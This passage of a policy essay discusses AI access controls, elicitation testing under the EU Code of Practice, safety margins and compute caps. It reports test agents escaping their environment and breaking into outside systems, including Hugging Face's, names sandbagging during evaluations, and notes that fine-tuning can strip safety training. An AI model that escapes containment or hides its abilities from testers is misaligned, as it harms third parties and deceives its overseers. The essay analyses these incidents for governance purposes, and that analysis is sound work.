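The provider of a hosted model can see the account, the number of tokens and usually the text. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps logs for 30 days by default to detect abuse, but approved customers can have it store nothing. When a harmful question is sent repeatedly, a filter has many chances to catch it, but the provider has no reason to object to a customer paying for many attempts at a mathematics problem.

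Rate limits would slow this scaffold only a little. In May 2026, Anthropic's lowest tier for paying developers allowed 8,000 to 80,000 output tokens a minute, depending on the model, and its highest tier allowed up to 800,000. If each call writes 10,000 tokens, the tree uses 850,000. Generating them would take between 11 minutes and an hour and 45 minutes on the lowest tier, while the limit on the highest tier would hardly matter.

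A scaffold that divides a harmful project into small tasks is harder to notice because each request may look innocent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state built its own software around Claude Code and used it against about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, after it had gone on for some time. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets.

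The bans cut off the accounts but could not remove the group's software or stolen data. Anthropic sees only the use of its own models, so it would not necessarily have known if the group had switched to another one. In Ansari's scheme, the group was a high-resource user. The three controls rated adequate against such a user are two ways of counting tokens and the signing of tool calls. These can help investigators, but none blocks a request.

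Detecting misuse and banning the accounts behind it has since become routine. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). It banned 11.4 million accounts for breaking its various rules between January and June 2026, so a provider can refuse service on a very large scale. The total doesn't show how many of those users opened new accounts, how much damage they had done before the ban or how many others Anthropic never noticed.

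### On rented chips

The user could instead rent a chip from a cloud company and run the tree on Qwen3-1.7B, the small open-weight model that Gai, Block and Risteski used. Alibaba, which developed the model, would see none of the requests. The cloud company would know who pays, which chips they rent and how heavily they use them, but it would not normally read the prompts.

The amount of computation would not expose the user. At 10,000 tokens per call, an H100 running at its full rated speed could finish the whole tree for one problem in about three seconds. Even if the real run took a hundred times as long, it would take only about five minutes. A larger open model would need several chips for longer, but many ordinary businesses also use that much computing.

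To learn more, the cloud company would have to look inside the customer's rented machine. Goemans and colleagues think this might require advances in confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed area of a chip where the cloud company cannot read it. An automatic check could in principle run inside the sealed area and report only clear signs of misuse. Ansari notes that inspecting individual requests is legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting.

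The cloud company can still refuse a customer whose name appears on a government list, or close an account after a warning from the police. But it can no longer filter each answer before the user sees it, which is the main advantage of a hosted service. The model's own refusals offer little protection, because the user can change the weights. Ansari cites experiments in which fine-tuning removed a model's safety training.

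### On privately owned hardware

Qwen3-1.7B needs about 3.4 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on an ordinary laptop. Once the user has downloaded the model and the instructions for the tree, both work offline, so no company can notice or refuse the run.

Restricting chips would not help much with models that run on laptops, because laptops are everywhere. It would matter more for the largest open models, which need expensive hardware that governments can track. Ansari therefore leaves private machines to hardware controls, the subject of a companion paper. Some networks also split a single request among many volunteers' computers, so no one machine handles the whole job.

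Access controls therefore slow a known technique mainly while it needs a model that only a few companies have. Some of the best evidence for these controls is that the most impressive scaffolds have mostly run on models at or near the frontier, so the model may still be the best point of control. Goemans and colleagues discuss this as an objection and answer that more and more people can get dangerous results as freely available models improve, even if the best results still require a frontier model.

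A closed model may stay ahead of open models for only months. A good scaffold can shorten that lead, because it may bring an existing open model up to the required level before the next one comes out.

Once an open model is good enough to help with a harmful project, a government can still restrict other things the project needs. Goemans and colleagues give the example of synthetic DNA. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to order it only from suppliers with robust screening. A supplier can refuse a suspicious order without knowing whether the customer used a hosted model, a model on a laptop or no AI.

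## The EU code of practice: testing as if users will elicit strongly

A developer cannot know which scaffolds people will write for a model after its release. But it can test the model with the best methods available and leave a safety margin between the capability those tests find and the level that would be dangerous. The European Union has built both practices into its rules for the most capable models.

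### What testers have to try

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is for providers of models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it commit to testing with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", and the glossary places the state of the art beyond what companies normally do. Testers should use scaffolds, tools, better prompts, fine-tuning and more inference compute. They also have to guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse during a test.

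The testers must at least match the elicitation skill of the people who might misuse the model. If the provider is worried about a criminal gang breaking into company networks, its testers need to be as good at building hacking scaffolds as the gang. They must also test the model in the way people are likely to use it. A provider that plans to sell a coding agent has to test the model inside an equivalent agent. If it knows that customers run similar models in a certain kind of scaffold, it has to test with that too, unless it can rule out the same use of its own model.

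Prompts and scaffolds add nothing to a model's training compute, but they count under the EU code of practice. They can also affect which models the rules cover because, according to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is classified as posing systemic risk.

Samwald and colleagues wrote that testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. For most risks, testers should have at least 20 business days. They also need enough computation for long and repeated runs, and engineers to check whether software bugs lowered the score. Faults in the set-up can matter a great deal, as they did when the ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move.

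Qualified outsiders must normally test the model as well. The provider then sends the Commission's AI Office a report that describes how its testers elicited the model and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The report must also justify the safety margin, for which the Code gives no number. The margin only has to be "appropriate" and allow for weak elicitation, later improvements and people getting around safeguards.

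### A voluntary code and its enforcement

The Code is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act, as the European Commission explains. The Act's own duties are binding. A company may meet them by other means, and following the Code is not conclusive proof that it has met them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

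Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order the provider to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions and keeps these powers for cases where discussions are not enough.

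The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the Commission had asked how companies use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. In early November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents during tests, some of which it had learned about from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

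Strong elicitation can itself be risky. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment where they were taking a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A tester who gives a capable model tools and plenty of computation also needs a test environment that can contain it. Legal experts doubt that the AI Act covers such accidents before a model goes on sale, but a Commission official has argued that it can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market.

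By mid-October, the Commission had found no breaches and imposed no sanctions. In November, campaigners and researchers complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties rely on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify test results (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026)). The AI Office has some scientific help, including a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead adviser whose work covers model testing (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

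Companies' published accounts of their elicitation are patchy evidence of how hard they tried. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practice of eight developers with the Code's standard. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its hacking tests and the results of five attempts per task in some tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Both are ways to use more inference compute. But a reader cannot tell from these details whether the prompts were good or which scaffolds the company never tried.

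### What extra effort added in 2024

In March 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured how much a modest extra effort could improve GPT-4's performance. It used 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a small website, estimating an unfamiliar quantity and answering hard science questions using the web. METR had not used any of these tasks in its development work.

METR began with a simple scaffold that let the model run commands and Python code. In this scaffold, GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions. The June 2023 version, which had that training, solved 30%.

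METR then kept the June version and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's standard format for calling tools, added tools for browsing, editing files and looking at images, and revised the prompts. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. This raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the margins of error were about six points either way, so the improvement was not statistically significant.

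METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to greatly improve a model that its developer has already trained well for this kind of work. It still expected "substantial headroom". Its staff could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, skipped several obvious techniques and did not focus on dangerous tasks, where developers may have left more room for improvement. But METR had also chosen tasks of suitable difficulty for these agents, which may have exaggerated the differences between them.

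Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model. A tester who assumes that a popular scaffold shows the model at its best could therefore be badly wrong.

Some later gains have been much larger. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for example, Land's scaffold beat GPT-5.2 alone by 20 points. This result shows that METR's eight points are not a safe general allowance, but not that the typical gap has grown, because the puzzles are very different from METR's mixture of tasks.

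*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, mentions gains equal to 5 to 20 times the training compute, a range that appears to come from the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues rather than a new measurement. The protocol is more useful for its advice on method, which is to set a proper baseline, run a pilot study, look for serious faults in the set-up and share negative results. The institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and finds that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another. Testers, like imitators, therefore need tacit knowledge, and a regulator has to hire people who have it.

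### Why a failed attempt proves so little

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, but when a model fails, the testers know only that it failed with their methods and budget.

Testers can miss attacks that users later find, partly because they make fewer attempts. Suppose a model finds a working attack in one of every 200 independent attempts. A tester who makes 100 attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99% chance of at least one success, and in hacking it is usually easy to tell which attempt worked. The tester could make more attempts, but they would only show how often this method succeeds, and nobody can test a model with a scaffold that hasn't been written yet. Even a good scaffold may fail to reveal an ability that the model conceals by sandbagging.

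Testers can therefore aim for maximal elicitation, the most that anyone could ever get out of a model, but they can never show that they have reached it. They can give a much better answer to a limited question, such as whether five good programmers with €100,000, three months and public methods could use the model to break into a typical company's network. A tester can hire five such people and find out, or at least run a smaller version of the experiment. The AI Security Institute similarly distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and access to compute.

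The Code requires providers to protect unreleased weights against theft by a group comparable to ten experienced security professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure. It gives no equivalent figures for people who misuse a model, so each provider decides how capable an attacker its testers have to match.

That choice can make a large difference. Ten attackers working for three months put in about 600 working days, while a test team of five has 100 if it gets only the 20 business days that the Code treats as a normal minimum. The attackers can also put all their effort into one project, while the testers have to cover many tasks. With a closed model, the testers have an advantage because they can use a version without safeguards, which outsiders normally cannot. They lose this advantage with an open-weight model.

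A conclusion about what a stated attacker can do also needs a date, because the same five programmers with the same money can do more once someone publishes a better scaffold.

### How far below the limit training would have to stop

A compute cap needs a margin for the same reason. Suppose legislators want to prevent anyone from having the capabilities of a plain model trained with T operations. If techniques applied after training have a compute-equivalent gain of G, a model trained with C operations can perform like one trained with C × G. Legislators therefore have to set the cap at T/G rather than T.

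If the EU's threshold were a cap, T would be 10^25 FLOP. Training would have to stop at 2 × 10^24 FLOP with a gain of 5, and at 5 × 10^23 with a gain of 20. DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal in both cases.

These limits allow only for techniques that exist when the licence begins. If G grows during the licence, the cap has to allow for the gain on the last day. The table shows the largest training run, in FLOP, that would keep the enhanced model within 10^25 until the licence ends. It uses the "purported" threefold yearly growth from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* and, for comparison, an arbitrary slower rate of 1.5 times a year.

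| Length of licence | G starts at 5, grows 1.5 times a year | G starts at 5, grows 3 times a year | G starts at 20, grows 1.5 times a year | G starts at 20, grows 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for growth | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| 6 months | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| 1 year | 1.3 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
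| 3 years | 5.9 × 10^23 | 7.4 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 |

For example, a gain that starts at 5 and triples each year reaches 135 after three years, and 10^25 divided by 135 is 7.4 × 10^22. The limits for a three-year licence differ by a factor of about 32, depending on which guesses legislators accept. The lowest limit is about twice the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would start to monitor training runs.

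Nobody knows the right value of G, and there may not be a single one. In the 2023 survey, tools helped greatly with questions of fact and not at all with translation. A cap has to use one number for every task, including dangerous ones that nobody has measured. If legislators used the largest gain on any test, they would forbid models that no technique could make dangerous. If they used an average, it would be too low for the tasks on which elicitation helps most.

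The same gain could also be counted twice. Much of the gain that researchers measured in 2023 is already built into current models. If officials chose T by watching what people did with models in ordinary scaffolds, T also includes some elicitation. In both cases, G should cover only what further techniques could add.

Growth is even harder to predict. Eli and Joel, who worked on the subject for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, warned that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork. A commenter on their post argued that AI systems might soon improve their own scaffolds quickly, because this doesn't require training a large new model. The table assumes steady growth, but a single discovery such as the reasoning recipe could use up several years' allowance at once.

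Once a model exists, testing its capabilities directly is better than converting everything into FLOP. Under the Code, providers define levels of risk mainly by what a model can do, and at least one level must be higher than the current model has reached. A compute cap is still useful before training, when there is no model to test.

### The cost of a margin

With a gain of 20, a cap aimed at 10^25 FLOP would forbid every model trained with more than 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The public would lose these models, many of which could be useful for programming, teaching or medical research, even if nobody would ever have found the technique that made them dangerous.

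Wide margins based on testing also burden small developers more, because a thorough test costs about as much for a model with 10,000 customers as for one with 100 million. In a statement republished by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter said they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon be a poor fit. Bertuzzi's report that tens of models would soon pass the threshold suggests they were right to worry.

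The Code lets small companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for support. A provider can also skip the outside evaluation if its model is no riskier than one that has already passed. But a small company that has to run the full tests must meet the same standard of elicitation as Google.

A fixed margin can reward bad testing. Suppose the danger level is 80 points on some test and every model must score at least 15 points below it. A developer that elicits carelessly measures 60 and passes, while a more careful one measures 70 on the same model and fails. The margin should therefore be wider after weak elicitation, and the Code lists under-elicitation among the things the margin must allow for. But the AI Office can apply this only if it can recognise weak elicitation in a provider's report.

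A narrow margin becomes a problem when somebody finds a technique that the testers missed. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can then add filters, restrict access or withdraw the model, though perhaps only after some harm. If the weights are public, the developer can do none of these things to copies that people have downloaded. This is a good reason to require a wider margin for open weights. A wider margin also makes sense for risks such as biological weapons, where a single failure could kill a great many people. It would be hard to justify for a hosted model whose worst likely misuse is petty fraud.

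### Testing again, or letting the licence expire

Approval under the Code has no expiry date, but the provider has to update its report when it has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Reasons can include further training, new tools, more inference compute, a change in how people build the model into software, a serious incident or a better way of testing.

Suppose an independent programmer publishes a scaffold that makes a released model much better at hacking. The provider might notice it, since the Code lists watching software repositories and public forums as an example of monitoring. If the provider decides that the scaffold seriously weakens its safety case, it has to reassess the risks and update the report "within a reasonable amount of time". If the risk has become unacceptable, the provider must take measures such as better safeguards, restricted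 access or withdrawal. Users can run the new scaffold throughout this process. If the provider wanted to release the same scaffold as a deliberate change to its own model, it would have to finish the assessment first.

Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip an update if the model's capabilities and "affordances", such as its access to tools and computation, have not changed. A provider could argue that somebody else's scaffold changes neither, because the weights and the service are the same. The duty to react to new kinds of use would still apply, but the provider would decide whether the change was important enough.

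An expiring licence would remove some of that discretion. The permission would end on a fixed date unless the developer had shown, using the best methods available at the time, that the model was still safe enough. The regulator would not have to hear about a new scaffold or prove that it mattered. The drawback is that the expiry date would be unrelated to when discoveries happen. A scaffold published a week after renewal could circulate for almost the whole term before the model had to be tested again, and in a quiet year everybody would pay for tests that found nothing new.

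A shorter licence allows a larger model at the start. In the table, if the gain triples every year, a one-year licence permits nine times as much training compute as a three-year one. But a developer that used the whole allowance could not renew the licence, because the enhanced model would have reached the limit by the end of the first year. Hospitals and companies that relied on it would then have to switch to something else.

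Frequent full tests also take a lot of staff time. At 20 business days each, two a year would occupy a team for about 40 of its roughly 250 working days, for one model and perhaps only one kind of risk. A provider could instead run each promising new public scaffold on a small, fixed set of tasks and repeat the full assessment only if the score jumped. The Code already provides for lighter tests at set times or when a model gets more inference compute. A regulator could add an expiry date for each full assessment, in case the provider missed something or chose not to look.

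This works only for a model that the developer or regulator can still switch off. When the licence for an open-weight model expires, the developer can stop distributing it and law-abiding companies may stop using it, but everybody else can keep their copies. The margin at release would have to cover every technique people might discover for as long as the model is worth using, which could be much longer than any term in the table.
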